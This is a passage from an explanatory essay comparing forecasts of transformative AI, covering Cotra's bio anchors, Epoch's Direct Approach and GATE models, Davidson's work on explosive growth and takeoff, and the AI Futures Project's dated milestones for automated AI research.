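Other readers noticed that her new probabilities rose by almost 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 and then by only 1 a year until 2050. Cotra defended the general shape of the forecast. She argued that spending on training was rising quickly because it had started from a low level, and that if the boom produced nothing transformative, developers would eventually struggle to keep increasing their budgets. There would be less reason for a forecast covering every way of building transformative AI, known or unknown, to peak during a spending boom.

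In 2022 DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that developers had been training networks that were too large on too little data, and that a smaller network trained on more data performs better for the same money. Cotra took this as a reason to expect transformative AI somewhat later, because she had based the network's size on the brain, and a network of that size now seemed to need more data. A reader replied that a cheaper way to train good models cannot delay their arrival. The disagreement is about whether the AI must have a brain-sized network or only has to reach a certain quality. If only quality matters, the size of the brain is the wrong starting point for the estimate.

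### Epoch's Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI published a method by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu called the Direct Approach, which, unlike Cotra's, doesn't use estimates of the brain's computing power. It starts from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that describe how a language model's errors in predicting text shrink as training grows.

Nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next, so some error is unavoidable. The error above that minimum measures how far the model's writing differs from human writing. A perfect judge gets a little evidence from each word about whether a model or a person wrote the text, and the smaller the excess error, the more words the judge needs. Barnett and Besiroglu could therefore estimate how much training a model needs to write a text of a given length that even a very good judge can't tell from a person's. They reasoned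 that a model that can do this for a text as long as a scientific paper could probably replace the person who writes such papers.

The length of the text has a similar role to Cotra's horizon, but it affects the answer far more. In Cotra's formula, a horizon ten times as long requires ten times as much computing. Under the scaling law from the Chinchilla experiments, the excess error is roughly inversely proportional to the 0.15th power of computing. Doubling the length of text that the model can imitate therefore takes about 90 times as much computing, and making it ten times as long takes about three million times as much. An AI that can imitate a paper thus requires far more computing than one that can imitate a page.

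Barnett and Besiroglu treated the result as an upper limit, because human judges are much worse than the perfect judge and an AI may do useful research long before its papers pass for human work. The method therefore gives a bound in the same sense as Karnofsky's reading of the anchors, but its requirement comes from measurements of real models. Its weak point is the inference that an AI that can imitate the text can also do the work, since a paper can look exactly like a real one even if nobody ran the experiment it reports.

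### How the inputs have held up since 2020

Cotra's largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in her model, and in Tom Davidson's later extension of it, with Epoch's data and projections. According to Astral Codex Ten's account of the comparison, effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, has grown about 10.7 times a year, while Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6 times. Over five years, that is a difference of more than 200 times. Their expectations for growth in budgets and the fall in hardware prices were both about right. But algorithms made training about 3 times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected about 1.3 times.

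Cotra said she had done very little research on this input. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, because researchers can work directly on improving performance on a narrow, well-defined test but couldn't do this for an AI that didn't exist yet.

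Her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error. Even the unadjusted figure corresponds to an improvement of only 1.7 times a year. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a network from 2012 had become an easy task.

Some critics had noticed the weakness. A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist complained that the model was mostly a restatement of the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, and added in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had forecast. Hobbhahn also argued that Cotra had made the model overconfident by using fixed growth rates instead of ranges. A range for algorithmic progress would have put more probability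 on early dates.

With the right growth rate, 10.7 times a year, the model gives a very different date of about 2031. The step from GPT-3 to the medium-horizon requirement is a factor of 10¹¹, which takes a little under 11 years at that rate. Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version and got 2030. Astral Codex Ten adds that the anchors matter surprisingly little. Dropping all of them except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast, because that anchor lies near the middle of the range.

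The corrected growth rate doesn't show that the requirement is right, but the requirement can now be partly tested. Growing 10.7-fold a year, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median around the end of 2024, and the world economy did not start to grow by 30 per cent a year. That counts against the lifetime anchor, which Cotra had given a weight of only 5 per cent. If this rate continues, effective compute will pass the short-horizon anchor's median around the end of 2027.

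## Forecasts that define transformative AI by its economic effect

Cotra's forecast depended on the judgement that AI able to do remote professional work would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, examined that judgement in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). Davidson called growth "explosive" if world output rises by more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, the world economy doubles in less than three years, compared with 23 years at 3 per cent, roughly the recent rate.

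This target specifies no tasks, no people to outperform and no architecture. Statisticians could settle whether it has been reached, which nobody could easily do for Karnofsky's AI that automates science. But a forecaster has to predict both when AI will reach some level of ability and how such AI will affect growth. Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2100 at more than 30 per cent and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third, for a combined probability of more than 10 per cent.

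Cotra's best guess for the same effect by the same year was 80 per cent, largely because her model assumes the growth will follow once the AI is affordable. Multiplying her figure by Davidson's one-third gives about 27 per cent, but his one-third is a minimum. It also applies to robots that can do any job more cheaply than people, including physical work, which is more than Cotra required.

### How more output could lead to more ideas

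World economic growth first exceeded 0.03 per cent a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent in about 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. Davidson attributes much of this acceleration to a feedback loop in which better ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Ideas can drive this loop because any number of workers can use the same one at once. Twice as many workers in twice as many workshops produce twice as much, and more than that if they have also found better methods.

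The loop ended in about 1880, when people in the richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. Since then, extra output has made people richer instead of more numerous, and income per head in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2 per cent a year. This weakens the extrapolation of economic history that Karnofsky used, which assumes that the workforce still grows with output. Davidson would not trust it unless somebody develops AI that can replace workers, so forecasters can't use it to predict when that AI will arrive.

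AI that can replace workers would restore the loop, because companies can manufacture it. In a hypothetical economy where machines do all the work, every $100 of machines might produce $32 of output a year. If the owners reinvest a quarter of that ($8) and $5 of machines wear out, the stock of machines grows by 3 per cent a year. If better ideas quadruple what each machine produces, the owners reinvest $32, and the stock grows by 27 per cent a year. A better idea therefore permanently raises this economy's growth rate. If the economy needed human workers, the owners would soon run out of people to operate the new machines, so each additional machine would produce less and growth would slow again.

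Explosive growth doesn't strictly require AI to do every task. In a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and keeping it high requires either automating every task or continually automating new ones. Davidson concluded from several such models that explosive growth would require AI to greatly speed up the automation of a very wide range of work in producing goods, doing research and putting new technology to use.

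### Hard tasks and harder ideas

An important objection follows from the same model. If one essential task stays hard to automate, AI could take over nearly everything else without causing explosive growth. The obstacle might be that people prefer a human for the task, as some do for a carer. Davidson found this objection partly convincing. He replied that firms might eventually automate the task or reorganise their work to do without it, and that growth could jump for some years even if they didn't.

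Ideas also seem to be getting harder to find. The number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while income per head grew at a constant rate, which suggests that each improvement takes more research than the last. Davidson answered that the growth models already include this effect. If output can buy AI researchers, the amount of research grows faster and faster, and with realistic parameter values this more than offsets the rising difficulty. His answer assumes that AI replaces researchers. If AI only assists them, the supply of research still depends partly on the number of people.

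Davidson was less sure about limits such as regulation, mining and the time that physical experiments take. He put the chance that one of them would prevent 30 per cent growth at less than half, but said he had spent very little time on the question. For comparison, China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 per cent a year from 1979 to 2018, about a third of that rate, by catching up with richer countries. Davidson also found no sign of an approaching acceleration in the economic data, and took that as a reason to doubt explosive growth before about 2040.

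### From 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks

In 2023 Davidson replaced the single threshold with a range. His report on AI takeoff for Open Philanthropy estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily do 100 per cent. "Readily" means roughly that firms could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year, whether or not they have done so. Davidson called the AI at the upper end AGI. He explains in a post about the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, that AGI has to match human professionals but may consist of many systems working together.

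Davidson measures the distance between the two points in effective compute. His best guess was that training the AI at the upper point takes 10,000 times as much as training the AI at the lower point. At the 3.6-fold annual growth that he and Cotra expected, developers would need about seven years to get from one to the other. The median time in Davidson's model is only three years, because investment rises as AI becomes more useful and because AI does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms.

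A much simplified version shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do another 20 per cent of tasks, including tasks in AI research, and that people move to the tasks it can't yet do. Suppose also that researchers' time is the only limit on progress.

| Tasks AI can do | Speed of research compared with no AI | Years until the next tenfold increase |
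|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.4 |
| 40% | 1.7 times | 1.1 |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 0.7 |
| 80% | 5 times | 0.4 |

The crossing takes 3.6 years instead of seven, and the last fifth of the tasks takes under five months. In reality, research also needs chips and money, which AI researchers can't produce as quickly as ideas, so partial automation alone would save less time than this.

Davidson expected clearly superhuman AI within a year of the upper end, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. That gives a government about four years between AI that could do a fifth of cognitive work and AI that surpasses people. This interval may be more useful to a planner than a date, but someone has to notice when it begins. The share of work in which people already use AI is a poor guide, since the definition also counts work that AI could readily do but that firms have not yet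 given it.

At the actual growth rate of 10.7 times a year, developers would close the 10,000-fold gap in just under four years even if AI contributed nothing to research. The size of the gap is still a guess, and a hundredfold gap would take half as long to close.

### GATE: how much automation explosive growth needs

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects a model of computing power to a model of the whole economy. Investment in chips and research produces effective compute, which determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. The digital workers, together with people and equipment, produce output, and the economy reinvests some of it in AI.

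Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth of 30 per cent a year requires AI that can do about 50 to 70 per cent of them. These results surprised them because, in the model, extra work on automated tasks only partly makes up for scarce work on the rest.

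The standard formula for such a relationship helps explain the result. Suppose AI can do a fraction f of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and people move to the others. The economy then gains as much as if its labour had multiplied by

(1/(1 − f))²·⁵⁴

where 2.54 follows from Epoch AI's default for how easily one task can replace another. For 30 per cent of tasks the result is about 2.5. If no displaced worker finds another task to do, the exponent falls to 1.54 and the result to 1.7.

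A 2.5-fold gain is equivalent to the workforce growing by 20 per cent a year if it happens over five years, but by less than 2 per cent a year if it happens over 50. Whether AI meets a growth threshold therefore depends heavily on how fast automation happens. If automating 30 per cent of the world's work took half a century, growth statistics might show nothing remarkable.

Potlogea and Ho also ran the model with three features that should slow growth: companies fail to capture the full value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will ever automate, and displaced workers don't move to other tasks. When AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, the economy in the model still grows by 12 per cent a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

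The model's dates are much less believable than this relationship between automation and growth. Its default forecast was 23 per cent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely. It also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that five of the largest American technology companies spent $448 billion on capital investment that year, less than 2 per cent of the model's figure. Either investors were missing an enormous opportunity, or they could see obstacles that the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho say they aren't sure which explanation matters more.

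Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, acknowledges that the model lets AI without a body replace people at every task, although in practice many tasks would need robots. The model also assumes that AI can eventually do any task, given enough computing power and innovation. The post's finding that the world could automate most tasks within two decades depends on this assumption, so readers who doubt the assumption have little reason to accept the finding.

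### Broad automation before automated research

Davidson's loop and Karnofsky's forecast both give research a central place. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, argued against this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They grant that AI used only to automate research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they think using AI for everything else would add more, and that AI will be able to do most other jobs before it can do research.

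Erdil and Barnett start their argument about value with American statistics. Output per hour grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute around 0.4 points of that, or a fifth, to public and private research. About half came from workers having more and better equipment, and the rest from things like improved management and learning on the job. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour, so a company selling AI workers would find most of its customers outside research.

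This probably undervalues research somewhat, because a discovery benefits many firms that never paid for it, and the benefits may take decades to arrive. Erdil and Barnett considered such spillovers and still doubted that research explains most productivity growth. They noted that even if research accounts for all productivity growth that doesn't come from equipment, a given percentage increase in research spending adds about half as much to output as the same percentage increase in labour.

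As evidence about the order of automation, Erdil and Barnett went through 14 tasks of a medical scientist, such as preparing tissue samples. They judged that an AI with abstract reasoning alone could do six of them, including one of the five most important. To replace the whole scientist, an AI would also have to handle equipment, coordinate with other people and keep a long project on course. They expect that an AI with all those abilities could do most ordinary jobs as well.

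The argument is weaker for AI research, most of which happens on computers. Erdil and Barnett reply that researchers need experiments, and experiments need chips. Economists have estimated that in American manufacturing, a 1 per cent change in the relative price of labour and equipment changes the ratio in which firms use them by only 0.7 per cent. If research labour and computing were no easier to substitute for each other, and mattered equally at the start, unlimited AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would speed up research only about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett say that nobody has a good estimate of how easily one can replace the other in AI research.

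They expect several waves of visible job losses before growth or science accelerates dramatically. If they are right, Karnofsky's AI that automates science and technology will come late, and a forecaster who waits for it will miss the transformation of the labour market. The better target would then be the share of all paid work that AI can do.

Erdil and Barnett still differ by 20 years on when American growth will exceed 5 per cent a year. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, an AI-generated summary of a discussion between the two, gives median dates of 2055–2060 for Erdil and 2035–2040 for Barnett. Barnett's median for 30 per cent growth is later, about 20 years after the 2025 discussion, partly because he sees only a 70 to 80 per cent chance that human-level AI would cause it. The higher threshold therefore delays his median by five to ten years, which is less than his difference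 with Erdil over 5 per cent growth.

Erdil gives almost the same date, about 2055, for AI that can do any remote job, so he does not expect a long delay between AI gaining that ability and its effect on the economy. His date is late because he thinks AI is far from doing long, ordinary tasks reliably. Barnett thinks more computing power and training could solve that problem within years.

### What forecasters expect if AI progress is fast

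Many economists expect late or modest effects for a different reason. In the best survey of experts on long-run growth that Davidson could find when he wrote, every respondent gave about a 90 per cent chance that income per head would grow by less than 5 per cent a year until 2100. The survey had not prompted them to consider advanced AI, and Davidson suspected that doing so might have changed their answers.

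The study by Karger and colleagues comes close to that test. In its slow scenario for 2030, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable doctoral student and complete half of the freelance software jobs that take a day. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the middle one 47 per cent and the fastest 14 per cent. In the fastest, AI does years of research in months or days and outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal. The institute's summary also includes robots that do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people, which makes the robots in this scenario similar to Davidson's.

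The table gives each group's median forecast of annual American growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, all scenarios | 2025–2029, fastest scenario | 2045–2049, all scenarios | 2045–2049, fastest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

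No group came near 30 per cent. The AI experts' last figure would just pass the 5 per cent threshold that Erdil and Barnett used, but the economists' would not, so a moderate threshold separates the groups and an extreme one does not. Everyone was much less certain about the fastest scenario. The economists' typical range for growth in 2045–2049, meant to have an 80 per cent chance of containing the outcome, was 1 to 7 per cent.

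Slow adoption could fully explain the economists' forecasts only if it lasted a very long time, because the last column describes a period 15 years or more after AI has surpassed people at most tasks. Some economists doubted that any rich economy could keep growing at double-digit rates, because none ever has. Davidson replied that the same argument, made in 1400, would have ruled out the growth of the past century. Other economists thought people might leave work in large numbers, which would reduce output, or that war or social collapse would follow such rapid change.

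None of these reasons directly addresses the point that AI workers can multiply. An economist who accepts that machines can do nearly everything faster than people and as cheaply has to explain what would stop their owners from building more. The shortages of energy and chips that some economists named could hold growth well below 30 per cent for years, but a forecast of 3.5 per cent two decades later also assumes that the shortages persist.

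### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the fullest case that AI's economic effects will be slow in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In their sense, even technologies as important as electricity and the internet are normal. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the spread of those products through the economy. Methods can improve very quickly, but products spread only as fast as people, organisations and laws change, so they expect the economic transformation to take decades.

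Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Self-driving cars have a related problem, because developers need experience on real roads to make a car reliable, and regulators reasonably want a reliable car before allowing it on many roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect much human work to become specifying what AI should do and checking the results, so people would stay involved and the process would still move at their pace.

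One reply is that new companies could drive the change. Like a factory built for electric motors, a new company that used AI for most of its work from the start would have little to reorganise, and it could take customers from older firms that were slower to change. Davidson similarly argues that countries would gain enormously from removing obstacles to growth, and that one country doing so would be enough to start the acceleration.

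This kind of competition works better in software than in medicine or law, where newcomers face the same licences and courts as everyone else. It also requires AI that can run most of a business reliably, and Erdil attributes the small effects so far to the lack of such AI. On that view, the slow spread of today's AI is weak evidence of how quickly a more capable AI would spread. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument covers AI that people have to supervise, and it is much weaker for AI that could also do the supervising.

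### What growth figures miss

By the autumn of 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and could complete software tasks that take a skilled person hours. In the latest figures that Karger and colleagues used, American output grew by about 2.4 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and equipment can't explain, grew by about 1 per cent a year. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, about 0.2 per cent of the roughly $50 trillion that Potlogea and Ho estimate the world pays its workers.

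A forecaster who defines transformative AI by growth can accept all of this and conclude that it hasn't arrived. But these figures would look much the same whether AI was years or decades from replacing most workers. In Davidson's takeoff model, AI goes most of the way from handling 20 per cent of tasks to handling 100 per cent in only a few years, and growth statistics cover only past years. In GATE, investment comes before output, so spending on chips and data centres should give earlier warning than GDP.

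Falling prices complicate the measurement further. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, customers would have to buy 13 times as much of the same AI each year to keep their spending level. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices, but that is difficult when the product changes every few months and people use much of it for free. Some of the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed also doubted that American GDP would mean much in a radically changed world.

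AI could also change the world enormously while output falls. METR allowed for this in a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, that asked whether the world's energy consumption would double within a single year, which would suggest extremely fast growth, or halve, which would suggest a catastrophe. It also asked about disasters on the scale of Covid. The eight experts on AI forecasting gave every such outcome a median probability above 18 per cent, while the ten superforecasters gave each less than 0.5 per cent.

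Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume that AI progress would become three times as fast, but a gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI. They doubted that even AGI would change energy use so quickly, citing physical limits and human intervention.

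## The AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will take over the research that produces better AI. This would happen before growth statistics could show a transformation, and people outside the AI companies might not notice it. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024, and its scenario *AI 2027* made it widely known. Since December 2025 it has published dates for a series of milestones and revised them every few months. It explains each revision, so readers can estimate how much of the change came from new evidence.

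### The milestones

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and the group's later posts define five milestones, in the order the group expects AI to reach them.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
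| Superintelligent AI Researcher | AI exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the margin by which that person exceeds the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

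SAR is much narrower than Karnofsky's AI that automates science and technology, because it covers only the work of an AI company. The group expects broader abilities to follow, since automated researchers would build AI that has them.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had earlier sorted AI into levels by how much it speeds up an AI company's staff, and TED-AI was one of the levels. On this scale, a threefold speed-up means that AI is as valuable to the company as having its staff work three times as fast. Vaguer forecasts are harder to check. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to restate the prediction more precisely before it could be checked. The post also argued that the prediction was unlikely to come true.

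AC and SAR depend on what a company would prefer, not on test scores. An AI company can train its models on material that resembles a known test, as it could with the Metaculus checklists. Tests also leave out much of what engineers do, such as deciding what to build or noticing that a colleague has misunderstood the goal. A company choosing between its engineers and its AI would take this work into account, along with speed and cost.

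The definition compares AI working alone with people who have no AI. A company would prefer to keep both, and AI can reach AC while people are still better at some parts of the job. An AI that needs three attempts where an engineer needs one could qualify if it works a hundred times as fast. But AI that cannot do one essential task at all, such as finding out why a large training run crashed, would not qualify, however fast it was at everything else. The December 2025 post also describes AC more strictly, as AI that can fully automate a company's coding.

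The drawback is that nobody can observe this preference. No company will dismiss its engineers or give up its AI to test it, and only the company knows enough to say which it would choose. Outsiders have to use something they can measure to infer how close AC is.

### From coding to superintelligence in three stages

The model that the group released in December 2025 simulates an AI company. In its first stage, AI takes over coding. The model estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) requires and when a company will have that much. It accounts for shortages of chips, energy or money, which would slow progress, and for AI's help with research, which would speed it up.

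To get from AC to SAR, AI also needs what the group calls research taste, the judgement to choose a direction, select experiments and learn from the results. Once coding takes almost no effort, a company can program every experiment its staff think of, but it doesn't have the chips to run them all. Better coding then adds little, and research speeds up mainly through better taste, which gets more out of the same chips. The length of this second stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when AC arrives and how quickly it improves.

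In the last stage, AI does all the research and each generation builds a better one. Better AI does research faster, but the easier ideas have already been used up. For example, if AI twice as capable does research twice as fast, and the next doubling of its abilities takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, that doubling takes three quarters of the time and progress keeps accelerating. If the next doubling takes three times as much research, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows until the company gets more chips.

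In some runs of the simulation, superintelligence follows SAR within months, and in others the acceleration fizzles out. With Eli Lifland's settings, the simulation gave a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of AC and a 43 per cent chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, partly because the simulation leaves out how AI could speed up chip production. The group has data for only some of the settings and guessed the rest.

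### Time horizons

In December 2025 the group used METR's time horizons to forecast when AC would arrive. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, has an AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A task's length is the time a person needs to do it, and the AI may finish much sooner. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 80 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the AI will succeed 80 per cent of the time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) found that the 50 per cent horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about 50 minutes.

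To date AC from this trend, a forecaster has to decide which time horizon AC requires. Kokotajlo first guessed an 80 per cent time horizon of three years, then lowered the guess to one year in April 2026 after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to AC. An AI might complete year-long projects with clear instructions and still be unable to run a company's software.

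The calculations in the table assume a working year of 2,000 hours and start from the best AI's time horizon in April 2026, which was an hour and a half at 80 per cent success.

| Time horizon needed for AC | First doubling takes | Later doublings take | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | The same | Autumn 2031 |
| 3 years | 4 months | The same | Spring 2030 |
| 1 year | 4 months | The same | Autumn 2029 |
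| 1 year | 4 months | 10% less time than the one before | Summer 2028 |

The last row is an example of superexponential growth. The group expects such growth because it thinks AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length. The time horizon would then be infinite, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite.

The assumption has a large effect on the date. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time, infinitely many doublings take only 40 months, so the curve reaches every possible requirement by August 2029. Tripling the requirement from one year to three then delays AC by about two months, instead of the six months it adds on a steady trend. In June 2025 the blogger titotal criticised the model behind *AI 2027* at length for relying on such a curve. Nostalgebraist, who had made a similar complaint about Cotra's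 model, argued that the *AI 2027* model gave readers who already doubted a near-term intelligence explosion no reason to change their minds. This is a fair criticism of the simulation as evidence, but the simulation still helps readers see which assumptions produce which date.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the shape of the curve. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI's 50 per cent time horizon is about 20 times, and perhaps more than 100 times, as long on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check as it is on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. A factor of 20 is a little over four doublings, or about 17 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Since engineers at an AI company do all these kinds of work,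 forecasters can defend very different time horizons for AC.

Equal proportional increases in the time horizon are not equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so some of the early growth in time horizons may have looked faster than the underlying progress.

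Critics also question whether the tasks represent real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score every task, that none involves working with other people or AI systems, and that few penalize mistakes. METR had itself listed most of these differences from real work. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. By November 2026, METR's staff were also finding AI capabilities harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

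### Coding uplift

In August 2026 the group switched to preferring coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. The uplift of an automated coder (AC) is easier to guess than its time horizon. If AI multiplies a company's coding output by 20, the company would be very unlikely to choose the engineers without the AI over the AI without the engineers.

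An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift at the leading companies was 2, that AC corresponds to 20 and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. It then has to grow from 1 to 19. The number of doublings is

log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25

which at five months each take about 21 months and give an AC date of May 2028. The table shows what happens when one of the inputs changes.

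| Uplift in August 2026 | Uplift at AC | Doubling time | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 4.95 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |

The uplift at AC has little effect on the forecast. In the group's full simulation, this uplift is 32, which adds about three and a half months. The doubling time and the present uplift matter much more, and the evidence for both is poor.

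The doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling every two months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead lengthened this to three and a half months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the staff were using by the end, was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower.

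People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a controlled trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. In February, METR (2026) reported that newer models do speed programmers up, but that its trial no longer gave a reliable figure, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part if they had to do some of the work without it. The trial had measured a speedup factor of between 1.04 and 1.2, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as a lower bound. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and concluded that the company's staff survey was little evidence of risk, because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

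The group points out that if staff overestimate their uplift by the same factor in every survey, the bias largely cancels out of the growth rate. But it still inflates the estimate of present uplift. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that by October 2026, staff using the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. Putting 12 into Kokotajlo's formula gives AC in early 2027, while putting in 1.04 gives 2030, so disagreement about how much AI already helps moves the forecast by about three years.

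### Revenue, and why the three methods agree

For a third estimate, the group extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. It finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The forecaster then has to guess what the company's revenue would be when it reached AC.

This guess is no easier than the one about time horizons, and revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for its customers. The growth rate also depends on which companies are counted. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic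 became a larger part of the total. The group expected Anthropic to slow soon and assumed growth of five- to sevenfold.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave almost the same date for AC. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the uncertain inputs for all three. The group acknowledges that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their existing beliefs.

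### Why the dates moved

Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In the scenario, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The group's simulation at the time gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly harder milestone than AC. Lifland's own median was 2030.

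Since then the medians of the two forecasters have moved as follows.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 delay came mostly from rebuilding the simulation. The group says its new simulation put full automation of coding three to five years later, and that the improvements to the simulation changed its views more than any new data did. The main change was a smaller speed-up from AI that only partly automates research. Replacing the superhuman coder with AC can't explain the delay, because AC is an easier milestone and should come sooner.

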